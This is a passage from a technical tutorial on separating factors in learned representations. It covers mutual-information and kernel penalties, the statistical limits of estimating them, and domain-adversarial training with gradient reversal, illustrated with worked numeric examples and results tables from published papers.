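| Leave-one-out | Upper | 76.2% | Training failed |
| CLUB, one random b per a | Upper | 94.6% | 90.6% |

InfoNCE trains a critic to pick the true partner out of a batch. The leave-one-out bound replaces p(b) with an average over the other examples in the batch. The lower bounds helped considerably despite their theoretical weakness. The leave-one-out bound did worse than either of them because it was numerically unstable, so being an upper bound is not enough to make a good penalty. These accuracies don't show how much information the blocks still shared.

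### HSIC and MMD, which need no second network

Kernel measures replace the critic with a fixed formula. A kernel k(x,x′) scores the similarity of two examples. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²), where h is the width. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions P and Q by the average similarity within and between them:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2 E[k(x,y)]

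Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same. If one factor has labels, a penalty can use them directly, for example by comparing the content blocks of Ana's recordings with those of Ben's.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the squared MMD between genuine and independent pairs of blocks, where the similarity of two pairs is the product of the similarities of their blocks. For a batch of n examples, a standard estimate is:

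HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K holds the similarities between all the a blocks, and L those between all the b blocks. H, the identity matrix minus a matrix with 1/n in every entry, removes the row and column averages. In the corpus of Ana and Ben, each of the four combinations makes up 40% or 10% of the texts, compared with 25% under independence. If the kernel is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones, the exact HSIC is the sum of the squared differences from 25%, which is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09.

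Both measures can be differentiated directly, so the encoder trains without an inner loop to keep a critic up to date. But the result depends heavily on the kernel. Suppose one coordinate of the content block has variance 1 for both speakers and a mean of 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.18. It falls to 0.03 with a width of 0.1, because almost no two examples count as similar, and to 0.01 with a width of 10, because almost all pairs do. Common remedies are to set the width to the median distance between examples or to add up several kernels of different widths.

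The values are also not in bits, so they don't limit what an attacker can recover the way MI does. If the kernel is the product x·x′, HSIC becomes the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of a and b, and detects only linear dependence. It is zero for the four points.

### The limits of estimation

Lower bounds on MI estimated from samples have a statistical limit that a better critic cannot remove. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any procedure that computes a lower bound from N examples and is correct with 99% probability for every distribution. They prove that for N ≥ 50, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability, however high the true MI is.

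A related proof for the KL divergence, which gives the tighter limit ln N, shows why. Suppose a procedure must compute a lower bound on KL(p ‖ q) from the exact distribution p and only N samples from q.

1. Mix a little of p into q: r = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.
2. Since r is at least p/N everywhere, KL(p ‖ r) is at most ln N.
3. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least ¼, none of N samples from r comes from the added part. Such samples look exactly like samples from q.
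4. The procedure has to be correct for r, so it must usually report at most ln N on these samples. It must then do the same for samples from q, even if KL(p ‖ q) is far higher.

For 10,000 examples, ln N is only 9.2 nats. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) draws the same conclusion, that the number of examples has to grow exponentially with the MI. Under this limit, confirming 20 nats would take about 485 million. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original analysis of MINE, which had claimed that far fewer examples are enough. Their result concerns guaranteed lower bounds, so an estimate without a guarantee can still be higher and roughly correct.

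The limit matters less for a penalty, because the aim is an MI near zero. Even with a batch of 64, ln N is 4.2 nats, and the blocks are likely to share more than that only early in training. But three other problems remain when the MI is near zero.

The first is chance. Suppose a corpus has 100 equally common speakers and 40 equally common kinds of speech sound, and that speaker and sound are independent. Counting combinations in 10,000 examples gives an apparent MI of (99 × 39)/(2 × 10,000) ≈ 0.19 nats, as much as the real dependence in the corpus of Ana and Ben. A flexible critic can likewise memorise accidental pairings, and the encoder then trains on noise. Measuring the MI on examples that the critic did not train on avoids mistaking these pairings for real dependence.

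Rare leaks are harder to find. If the content block fully identifies which of the 100 speakers is talking, but only in one recording out of 1,000, the leak adds just 0.005 nats to the MI, and 94% of batches of 64 contain no such recording.

Finally, an estimate of zero may only mean that the critic is too weak. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) found that neural estimators are reliable when the dependence involves only a few underlying dimensions, the critic is flexible enough to capture it, and there are enough examples. They can then work even with fewer examples than the data have dimensions. If the dependence is spread over about as many dimensions as the data have, even the largest realistic number of examples may be too few.

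More computation doesn't reliably help either. Foresti and Butakov (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared classical and neural estimators with newer, more computationally demanding ones, and found data on which each class does badly. It is therefore sensible to check the final dependence with a different type of estimator from the one used in training.

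### When one block is empty

Independence and good reconstruction do not guarantee a useful split. If one block encodes the whole input and the other is constant, their mutual information is zero and the reconstruction can be perfect. A reconstruction term only prevents both blocks from being uninformative at the same time.

The prediction terms in the objective above rule this out. Block a has to encode the speaker and block b has to encode the words, and the MI penalty keeps each block from also encoding the other's factor. If only one factor has labels, engineers can reconstruct the input from each block separately as well as from both together, or make one block too small to hold everything.

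In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026) show what happens without such a safeguard. They analysed gene activity in 13,999 blood cells from eight lupus patients. Some cells had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. A shared block z should encode cell type, and a condition block w should encode the treatment's effect. The table shows how well clusters in z match the labels, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

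| Method | Cell type in z (higher is better) | Treatment in z (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CSVAE without adversary | 0.702 | 0.187 |
| CSVAE with adversary | 0.406 | 0.002 |
| DisCoVR | 0.716 | 0.002 |

CSVAE, an earlier method, reconstructs the cell only from w and the treatment label, so nothing forces z to contain useful information. Adding an adversary removed the treatment from z, but also much of the information about cell type. DisCoVR, the new method, removed the treatment from z and kept the information about cell type. It also uses an adversary, but it reconstructs each cell twice, once from z alone and once from both blocks.

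Slavutsky and colleagues also varied the weight of the adversary in experiments on simulated data. The data were points on a rolled-up sheet, each labelled according to its position along the roll, and 30% of the labels were then flipped at random. The table gives the information in nats. The first three columns of estimates come from a nearest-neighbour method.

| Adversary weight | Label in z | Label in w | MI between blocks | MI between blocks (MINE) |
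|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.887 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.480 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.179 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 4 roughly halved the MI between the blocks, but the label stayed in the wrong block. It moved to w only at a weight of 6. A lower MI therefore doesn't show that each factor is in its intended block. The two estimators ranked the settings in the same order, but their values differed by a factor of 4 to 12, so a threshold such as "below 0.1 nats" means little unless the estimator is specified.

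### Voice conversion

Voice conversion swaps the speaker block of a recording, as Guta and colleagues did. To make Ana's greeting sound like Ben, a model decodes the greeting's content block b with a speaker block a from any recording of Ben. The model usually computes one b for each short frame of sound, often about 100 per second, and one a for the whole recording.

An empty a and an empty b cause different failures. If b encodes everything and a is constant, replacing Ana's a with Ben's changes nothing, and the result still sounds like Ana. If a encodes everything, the result is Ben's recording, including his words. Using one small speaker block per recording makes the second failure unlikely, because the block is too small to encode a sequence of words. Preventing the first requires both the MI penalty and a term that makes a predict the speaker.

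A leak that looks negligible in a single frame can be serious over a recording. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally common and one frame of b lets an attacker guess the speaker correctly 55% of the time. The MI is 1 − h(0.55) ≈ 0.007 bits, or 0.005 nats. If errors are independent across frames, a majority vote over the 300 frames in three seconds of speech identifies the speaker about 96% of the time.

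An estimate from a single batch can't detect such a leak. Even with a perfect critic, the log ratio is ln 1.1 for a correct guess and ln 0.9 for a wrong one, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Its average over 64 frames has a standard error of 0.0125 nats, 2.5 times the leak. With 10,000 frames, the standard error drops to 0.001. It is therefore better to apply the penalty to a summary of b over the whole recording, and to test for leakage on whole recordings too. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so a real attacker would gain less from each extra frame than if the frames were independent.

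### Shared and private blocks

Multimodal models combine several kinds of input, such as the text, sound and video of one clip. A common design gives each modality a shared block for what it has in common with the others and a private block for the rest. *MIDAS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to classify a speaker's opinion as positive or negative when parts of the input are missing.

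Their penalty needs neither a critic nor an approximation of p(b|a). If the encoder draws the shared block s and the private block e independently for a given input x, then:

I(s;e) = I(s;x) + I(e;x) − I(x;s,e)

The KL terms of a variational autoencoder (VAE) are upper bounds on I(s;x) and I(e;x), and the accuracy of a decoder that reconstructs x from both blocks gives a lower bound on I(x;s,e), up to a constant. Combining these bounds gives an upper bound on I(s;e), also up to a constant. Minimising this bound compresses each block while keeping the pair informative about x.

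Three further terms keep the blocks useful. The first raises the MI between the shared blocks of different modalities, so a lower bound is appropriate. The second trains a simple classifier to predict positive or negative opinion from each shared block. The third reconstructs the complete input features from both blocks, even when the encoder received incomplete ones. Wen and colleagues removed each term in turn and averaged the results over ten levels of missing data, from 0% to 90%. MOSI contains English video clips, and CH-SIMS contains Chinese ones. The correlation is between predicted and true opinion scores.

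| Version | MOSI accuracy | CH-SIMS accuracy | CH-SIMS correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 71.9% | 73.7% | 0.427 |
| No MI penalty between shared and private blocks | 70.6% | 72.6% | 0.264 |
| No alignment of shared blocks | 70.8% | 73.3% | 0.408 |
| No prediction from shared blocks | 62.0% | 72.4% | 0.317 |
| No reconstruction of complete features | 71.2% | 72.9% | 0.419 |

Removing the MI penalty lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on each dataset, but it greatly reduced the correlation on CH-SIMS. Removing the prediction term harmed performance most on MOSI, where training failed from some random starting points. The experiment does not establish that separation caused the gains, because the MI penalty also compresses each block, which can improve predictions by itself, and Wen and colleagues did not measure how much information the blocks shared.

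The number of blocks can grow exponentially with the number of modalities. Ten modalities have 1,023 possible combinations, each of which could share information that the others lack. *RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) separates only what each pair of modalities shares, which takes 180 blocks for ten modalities. It also penalises covariances, instead of the MI, between one modality's private block and the other's shared block, similar to HSIC with a product kernel. This takes little enough computation to apply to every pair but, like DIP-VAE, misses nonlinear dependence.

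On video clips with text, they tested whether a private block could reconstruct the other modality. It could not, but neither could the private blocks of the three competing methods, so the test gives no evidence that the covariance penalty separates better than the alternatives.

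## Removing a labelled factor with an adversary

If the unwanted factor has labels and no later user needs it, engineers can penalise I(z;d), the mutual information (MI) between the whole representation z and the label d, instead of keeping a block for the factor. The best-known way to do this is domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). They wanted to train a classifier on a source domain, where every example has a class label, and use it on a target domain, where no example does. The same procedure can remove a speaker's identity or a person's sex when d is the label for that factor.

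### Gradient reversal

Suppose hospital A has X-rays labelled as healthy or diseased, and hospital B has X-rays without these labels. Three networks train together:

1. The encoder turns each X-ray into a representation z.
2. The task classifier predicts the disease from z. It trains only on scans from hospital A.
3. The adversary predicts from z which hospital the scan came from. It trains on scans from both.

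The objective combines the losses of the two classifiers:

E = L_task − λ L_domain

Each loss is a cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. The encoder and the task classifier minimise E. The adversary maximises it, so it minimises its own loss. With a learning rate μ, the encoder's parameters θ change as follows:

θ ← θ − μ ( ∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ )

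Ganin and Lempitsky place a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer outputs its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The encoder's update therefore subtracts that gradient, where ordinary training would add it. Standard software can then train all three networks in a single pass. Schmidhuber had used the same sign flip in 1992.

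For one update, take a scan from hospital A with a disease, described by a single number x = 2. The encoder computes z = wx with w = 1, so z = 2. The adversary gives hospital A the probability s(0.5z) = 0.73, where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. The task classifier gives the disease the probability s(z) = 0.88. The gradients with respect to w are −0.27 for the domain loss and −0.24 for the task loss. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1:

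- The adversary raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.55 and becomes more confident about hospital A.
- The task classifier raises its weight from 1.00 to 1.02.
- The encoder changes w by −0.1 × (−0.24 + 0.27), from 1 to 0.997.

The task loss alone would have raised w to 1.024, and the reversed domain loss alone would have lowered it to 0.973. These changes almost cancel because the feature reveals both the disease and the hospital. The update would shrink w if the feature revealed only the hospital, and increase it if the feature revealed only the disease.

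### What the game minimises

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive the connection to MI in three steps:

1. By definition, I(z;d) = H(d) − H(d|z). The data fix H(d), so the encoder can change only H(d|z).
2. The cross-entropy of any adversary is at least H(d|z). It equals H(d|z) when the adversary outputs the true probabilities p(d|z).
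3. With the best possible adversary, L_domain = H(d) − I(z;d). An encoder that maximises this loss therefore minimises the MI.

If the two hospitals contribute equally many scans, the best adversary's loss is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. When the loss reaches this maximum, z has the same distribution in both hospitals, so it is domain-invariant. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) motivates the method differently, with a bound on target-domain error that shrinks as the domains become harder to distinguish.

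With an imperfect adversary, H(d) − L_domain is only a lower bound on the MI. If the adversary's loss is 0.47 nats, z has at least 0.22 nats of information about the hospital, but may have more. The encoder can therefore lower the bound without removing the information, as it can with MINE.

### Weak adversaries and swapped labels

A weak adversary, like the simple critic in the MINE example, can miss all of the information. If z is equally likely to be −1 or 1 for scans from hospital A and is always 0 for scans from hospital B, a linear adversary cannot lower its loss below that of guessing, although one with a hidden layer can identify the hospital every time.

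Even a sufficiently flexible adversary can lag behind the encoder. Suppose z equals a for every scan from hospital A and −a for every scan from hospital B, and the adversary gives hospital A the probability s(uz). The encoder controls a, and the adversary controls u. If there is no task loss, λ = 1 and the steps are very small, the pair moves in a circle:

| Stage | a | u | Domain loss | MI between z and hospital |
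|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The adversary has learned the rule | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| The hospital is hidden | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The encoder has overshot | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| The hospitals have swapped places | −1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The encoder doesn't stop at a = 0 because u is still 1 there, so the reversed gradient pushes a below 0. The adversary then predicts the wrong hospital, which raises its loss above ln 2, although anyone could recover the right one by inverting its answers. A loss of 0.69 also doesn't prove that the hospital is hidden, since three of the five stages have this loss and only one hides it. With larger steps, the pair (a, u) spirals outwards.

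Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analysed this instability in *Domain Adversarial Training* by treating training as a game between the three networks. They show that, near a well-behaved equilibrium, gradient descent with reversal is guaranteed to converge only if the learning rate is below a limit. They recommend Runge–Kutta methods, which compute the gradient at several trial points before each step. In the circular example with μ = 0.2, a² + u² grows by about 1% per ordinary step near the centre, but only about 0.0025% per step of a second-order Runge–Kutta method. In their experiments, these methods improved results by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations, although each iteration requires more gradient computations.

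With more than two labels, the encoder can fail by leaving information about the label that doesn't affect the adversary's loss. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, compare two predictions for an example of class 1, (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The adversary's loss is the same for both because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. But the first prediction contains information, since it gives class 3 about three times the probability of class 2.

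### Replacing reversal with a confusion loss

Roy and Boddeti therefore train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction, so that every label looks equally likely. Losses with this goal are often called confusion losses. Another version minimises the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform distribution over the labels. The adversary still trains on the true labels.

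The table compares the gradients that reach the encoder through the adversary's logit when there are two domains. A positive gradient lowers the adversary's confidence in the correct domain.

| Encoder's objective | Adversary 99% sure of the correct domain | 50% sure | 1% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Make the adversary predict the wrong domain | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
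| Match an even split | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Maximise the entropy | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

Gradient reversal gives the encoder almost no signal when the domain is easiest to recognise, and the strongest signal when the adversary is already wrong. Rewarding the encoder when the adversary predicts the wrong domain strengthens the signal when the domain is easy to recognise, but still pushes the encoder towards swapped labels. Both confusion losses have zero gradient when the adversary gives each domain a probability of 50%, and the gradient changes sign beyond that point. In the circular example, a therefore approaches zero from either side and stays there. The entropy version has a weak gradient when the adversary is very confident, which may slow the start of training.

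Maximising the entropy also doesn't require the unwanted label, so the encoder can use examples that lack it. Roy and Boddeti report better results than their baselines on most of their tasks, which included making predictions from personal records and recognising faces under different lighting.

### Settings that stabilise training

Ganin and colleagues start with λ near zero, so that an untrained adversary doesn't add noise to the encoder. If p is the fraction of training completed, they set:

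λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

This gives λ = 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 halfway through. They use this λ only for the encoder and train the adversary at full strength from the start. They did not tune the schedule, but it has become a convention. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses it unchanged to adapt a brain-scan model from adults to newborns.

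The adversary needs enough capacity to find nonlinear traces of the factor. Ganin and colleagues mostly used two hidden layers of 1,024 units, but a single layer of 100 units for MNIST digits to save time. They call these choices arbitrary. Moyer and colleagues suggest training the adversary more than the encoder, which brings it closer to the best possible adversary. Engineers can also train several adversaries with different sizes or starting points, since a change that defeats one may not defeat the others.

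Alternating updates give the adversary time to catch up. *Fader Networks*, described below, updates the adversary, then trains the encoder against the updated version. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a method for defending language models against harmful instructions, alternates between longer phases of training only the classifier and only the main network. The paper reports that gradient reversal worked less well and suggests that this may be because the two networks need large gradients at opposite times. This explanation agrees with the first row of the table above.

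Differences in dataset size between domains can also distort the adversary's signal. Ganin and colleagues draw half of each batch from each domain. *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (2026), which studies elbow fractures, reweights the domain loss so that the larger dataset does not dominate.

In *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, Jung and Kim (2020) removed speaker information from the text representation of a speech synthesiser. They limited the gradients because single outliers can produce very large ones. On a five-point scale, average ratings rose from 2.38 to 3.33 for similarity to the intended speaker and from 2.17 to 3.04 for naturalness. Only six people rated the speech, and each heard four sentences per system.

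Earlier multilingual work had found lower naturalness with a similar adversary. Jung and Kim point out that each language there had only one speaker, so the speaker and the speech sounds always occurred together. With such data, an encoder cannot remove information about one without damaging information about the other, whatever the training settings.

### The original results

Ganin and colleagues tested their method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), mainly on images of digits and traffic signs. The table shows accuracy in the target domain. The last column is for a network trained with the target labels, which the other two networks did not receive.

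| Source and target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs to real signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN closed about 43% to 80% of the gap between the first and last columns. It failed in the reverse direction, from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25% with or without the adversary. MNIST digits are much more uniform than photographs of house numbers, and a network trained on them learned features that strongly separated the two domains.

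The gains were smaller for text. Ganin and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and tested them on another, such as kitchen appliances. Average accuracy over 12 such pairs was 76.3% for DANN and 76.1% for the same network without an adversary. On photographs of office objects, DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% when the source was Amazon product pictures and the target was webcam images. It added at most 1.4 percentage points between webcam images and those from a better camera, where accuracy was already above 96%.

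### Editing attributes with Fader Networks

An adversary can also help a user control a factor. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) trains an encoder and a decoder to change an attribute in a photograph of a face, such as whether the person wears glasses, without pairs of photographs with and without it. The encoder turns the photograph into z, and the decoder reconstructs it from z and the attribute label. Without an adversary, z contains the attribute, so the decoder learns to ignore the label and changing the label has no effect. If the adversary removes the attribute from z, the decoder has to use the label.

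Lample and colleagues reward the encoder when the adversary predicts the wrong attribute. They raised λ, the weight on this reward, from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps and found this gradual increase critical. The images become blurry if λ is too large, and the edits become ineffective if it is too small. Dropout in the adversary, which randomly switches off some of its units during training, also helped greatly.

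People then judged whether edited photographs looked real and which attribute value they showed. IcGAN is an earlier method for the same task.

| | Open or closed mouth | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks real, unedited photographs | 92.6% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
| Looks real, *Fader Networks* edits | 79.0% | 31.4% | 45.3% |
| Looks real, IcGAN edits | 11.4% | 22.9% | 9.6% |
| Shows the new attribute, *Fader Networks* | 66.2% | 97.1% | 76.6% |
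| Shows the new attribute, IcGAN | 10.1% | 9.9% | 47.5% |

*Fader Networks* did better on every measure, but the smiles that people recognised most reliably were also the edits that looked least real.

### Adversaries that receive the class

An ordinary adversary compares the domains as a whole. Its loss can reach its maximum even if the diseased scans from one hospital overlap with the healthy scans from the other. If both domains have class labels y, engineers can also give the adversary the true class. The best adversary's loss is then H(d|y) − I(z;d|y), so the encoder minimises the conditional mutual information (CMI). Conditioning on the class is correct when the class influences the unwanted factor, as with the drainage tubes in chest X-rays.

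The adversary should take the class as an input, not predict it. If it predicted both the class and the domain, the reversed gradient would also remove information about the class.

In most domain adaptation, the target domain has no class labels, so *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses the task classifier's predictions instead. Its method, CDAN, multiplies every feature in z by every predicted class probability and gives the products to the adversary. With 256 features and 10 classes, the adversary receives 2,560 numbers. If the classifier is certain of a class, only the 256 numbers for that class are nonzero, so the adversary can easily learn a separate rule for each class. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies CDAN to measurements of quantum systems and also gives less weight to examples with uncertain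 predictions.

CDAN gives its adversary the predicted class along with z, so it does not minimise the CMI given the true class. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that CDAN and DANN have the same objective when the adversaries have unlimited capacity and both domains share a task classifier. The predicted class is a function of z, so a flexible enough adversary could compute it from z. Any advantage of CDAN must therefore come from making the problem easier for adversaries of limited capacity.

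### A bound without an adversary

Moyer and colleagues avoid the game by minimising an upper bound on I(z;d). Because the encoder computes z from x alone, z cannot contain information about d that is absent from x. This gives:

I(z;d) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|d) = I(z;x) − H(x|d) + H(x|z,d)

The data fix H(x|d). The reconstruction error of a decoder that receives both z and d, measured as a negative log probability, is an upper bound on H(x|z,d). The penalty is therefore, up to a constant:

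average KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) + reconstruction error from z and d

The first term penalizes all information in z, while the second decreases only when z contains information that helps reconstruction. Since the decoder already receives d, storing d in z increases the first term without reducing the second. To avoid computing q(z), Moyer and colleagues replace the first term with the average KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussians for pairs of inputs in the batch.

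They compared this penalty with an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues and with the variational fair autoencoder (VFAE), which uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The Adult dataset contains 45,222 census records, and the German dataset contains 1,000 financial records. In the table, the attacker tries to predict a person's sex for Adult and age group for German. The first row gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

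| Method | Adult: attacker | Adult: task | German: attacker | German: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 67.5% | 75.2% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| VFAE | 88.2% | 84.2% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Adversary | 88.8% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 77.6% | 84.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% |

On the Adult dataset, representations trained with the new penalty leaked much less about the labelled factor than those from the other methods, at the same or better task accuracy. An attacker could still predict the factor 10 percentage points better than guessing. The German dataset is too small to separate the methods clearly.

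The adversarial method had looked successful during training because its own adversary predicted the label badly. Moyer and colleagues concluded that the encoder and adversary had become stuck in a poor solution. They could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, so a better-trained adversary might have narrowed the difference. Their own method also has a drawback, since it needs a decoder for the full input, which is harder to train for images than for short records.

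### Gradient reversal in 2026

Gradient reversal remains in use, with mixed results. *LeCellModel* (2026), a model of gene activity in single cells, uses it to remove differences between batches of cells from different experiments. Removing the adversary lowered a combined score for mixing batches and preserving biological differences by 0.09 to 0.20, and the part that measures mixing fell the most. To help stabilise training, the model also limits how sharply the adversary's output can change and softens the adversary's training labels.

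Liang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared two ways of training a fake-speech detector on 12 datasets. One version used gradient reversal to hide which dataset a recording came from, and the other learned to predict both the dataset and whether the speech was real. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags real speech as fake. The average uses a separate threshold for each test set, while the pooled figure uses one threshold for all.

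| Training | Average error | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.48% | 12.60% |
| Predict the dataset | 8.24% | 13.05% |
| Hide the dataset | 9.38% | 11.93% |
| Hide the language | 11.19% | 12.94% |

Training the model to hide which dataset a recording came from helped when all test sets shared one threshold, as they would have to for recordings of unknown origin. Training it to predict the dataset worked better when each test set had its own threshold. Hiding the language, which another model had guessed for each recording, gave worse results on both measures than using no adversary.

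*Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) keeps gradient reversal but drops the separate adversary. Its method, DALN, compares the task classifier's predictions in the two domains. It arranges the class probabilities for a batch in a matrix and computes the nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is high when predictions are confident and varied. For two examples and two classes, the norm is 2 if the classifier confidently predicts a different class for each, 1.41 if it confidently predicts the same class for both, and 1 if it gives every class 50%. The classifier learns to widen the difference between the source and target norms, and the encoder learns to narrow it.

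The table gives the average change, in percentage points, relative to a model without adaptation. The change is in recall averaged over classes for emotions and in accuracy for Parkinson's disease.

| Task and change of domain | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, another English dataset | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Emotion, another language | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Emotion, added noise | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
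| Parkinson's disease, added noise | +10.2 | +10.7 | +14.6 |

DANN made results worse in 10 of the 12 tests between languages, by as much as 25.6 points. Its success on Parkinson's disease suggests that it works better when the domains differ only in noise and contain the same speakers and sentences. DALN had the best average in every setting, although its lead over CDAN was statistically significant in only two of the four. Kaloga and Kodrasi froze the speech encoder and trained only a small network on top, so an adversary that could change the whole encoder might perform differently. They also chose every hyperparameter without target labels, as a real user would have to.

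## Aligning domains that differ in their classes

Domain adaptation reduces the need for labelling. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) reports that annotating one street photograph in the Cityscapes dataset took about an hour and a half, whereas computer-generated street scenes come with labels. Engineers would like to train a model on the generated scenes and use adversarial training to make it work on the photographs. But adversarial training can make the features of the two domains indistinguishable and still leave the classifier wrong about much of the target domain. This is unavoidable if the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, and it can happen even if the proportions are the same.

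### The bound behind domain-adversarial training

In 2007, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the bound that later motivated domain-adversarial training. For a classifier h with error rates ε_S(h) in the source domain and ε_T(h) in the target domain:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ

The domain distance d compares how often two classifiers disagree in the source and in the target, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of classifiers that the model could learn. The best joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier h* can reach. The proof has three steps:

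1. If h is wrong about a target example, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of d, P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + d.
3. Two classifiers can disagree about a source example only if one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound. Using a finite sample to estimate the error and the distance adds another term, which shrinks as the sample grows.

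Training lowers the source error and the domain distance. Measuring λ, the best joint error, requires target labels, so researchers usually assume that it is small. That may be reasonable for the original inputs, since one radiologist can read scans from both hospitals. But the classifier works on the representation, and the encoder can change λ during training. The training objective doesn't penalize an increase. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that the classifiers available on a fixed representation are a subset of those available on the inputs. The best joint error on the representation therefore can't be lower than on the inputs, and it may be much higher.

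### Perfect alignment with the wrong labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which λ rises from its lowest possible value to 1. Each input is a single number:

| | Input x | Input has label 1 if | Representation z | Representation has label 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Uniform on (−1, 0) | x > −½ | x + 1 | z > ½ |
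| Target | Uniform on (1, 2) | x < 3/2 | x − 1 | z < ½ |

On the inputs, a classifier that gives label 1 to everything between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ = 0. The encoder then shifts both domains onto the interval (0, 1), where they have the same distribution and no adversary can tell them apart. But the correct labels for each z are now opposite in the two domains, so any label a classifier gives is right in one and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and a classifier with 5% error in the source has 95% error in the target.

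The two classes are equally common in both domains, so different class proportions do not cause the failure. An encoder that mapped the target to z = 2 − x would also match the domains perfectly, and the labels would agree. Both encoders allow zero source error and reduce the adversary to chance, so the training objective does not favor the one that makes the labels agree.

Johansson and colleagues found the same ambiguity when an encoder only drops a feature. For example, suppose the data lie in a square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The source fills the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target fills the other two. Either coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. An encoder that keeps only the vertical coordinate has a target error of 0, but one that keeps only the horizontal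 coordinate has a target error of 1, because label 1 is on the left in the source and on the right in the target.

In both examples, the label depends on the input in the same way in the two domains, a condition called covariate shift. This condition fails for the representation because the encoder is not invertible and gives the same z to a source input and a target input with different labels. An invertible encoder avoids this problem, but it can't make domains overlap if they didn't already. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest adding a reconstruction term that keeps the encoder close to invertible. This limits the loss of information, but the loss that remains in the target can't be measured without labels.

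### Domains that do not overlap

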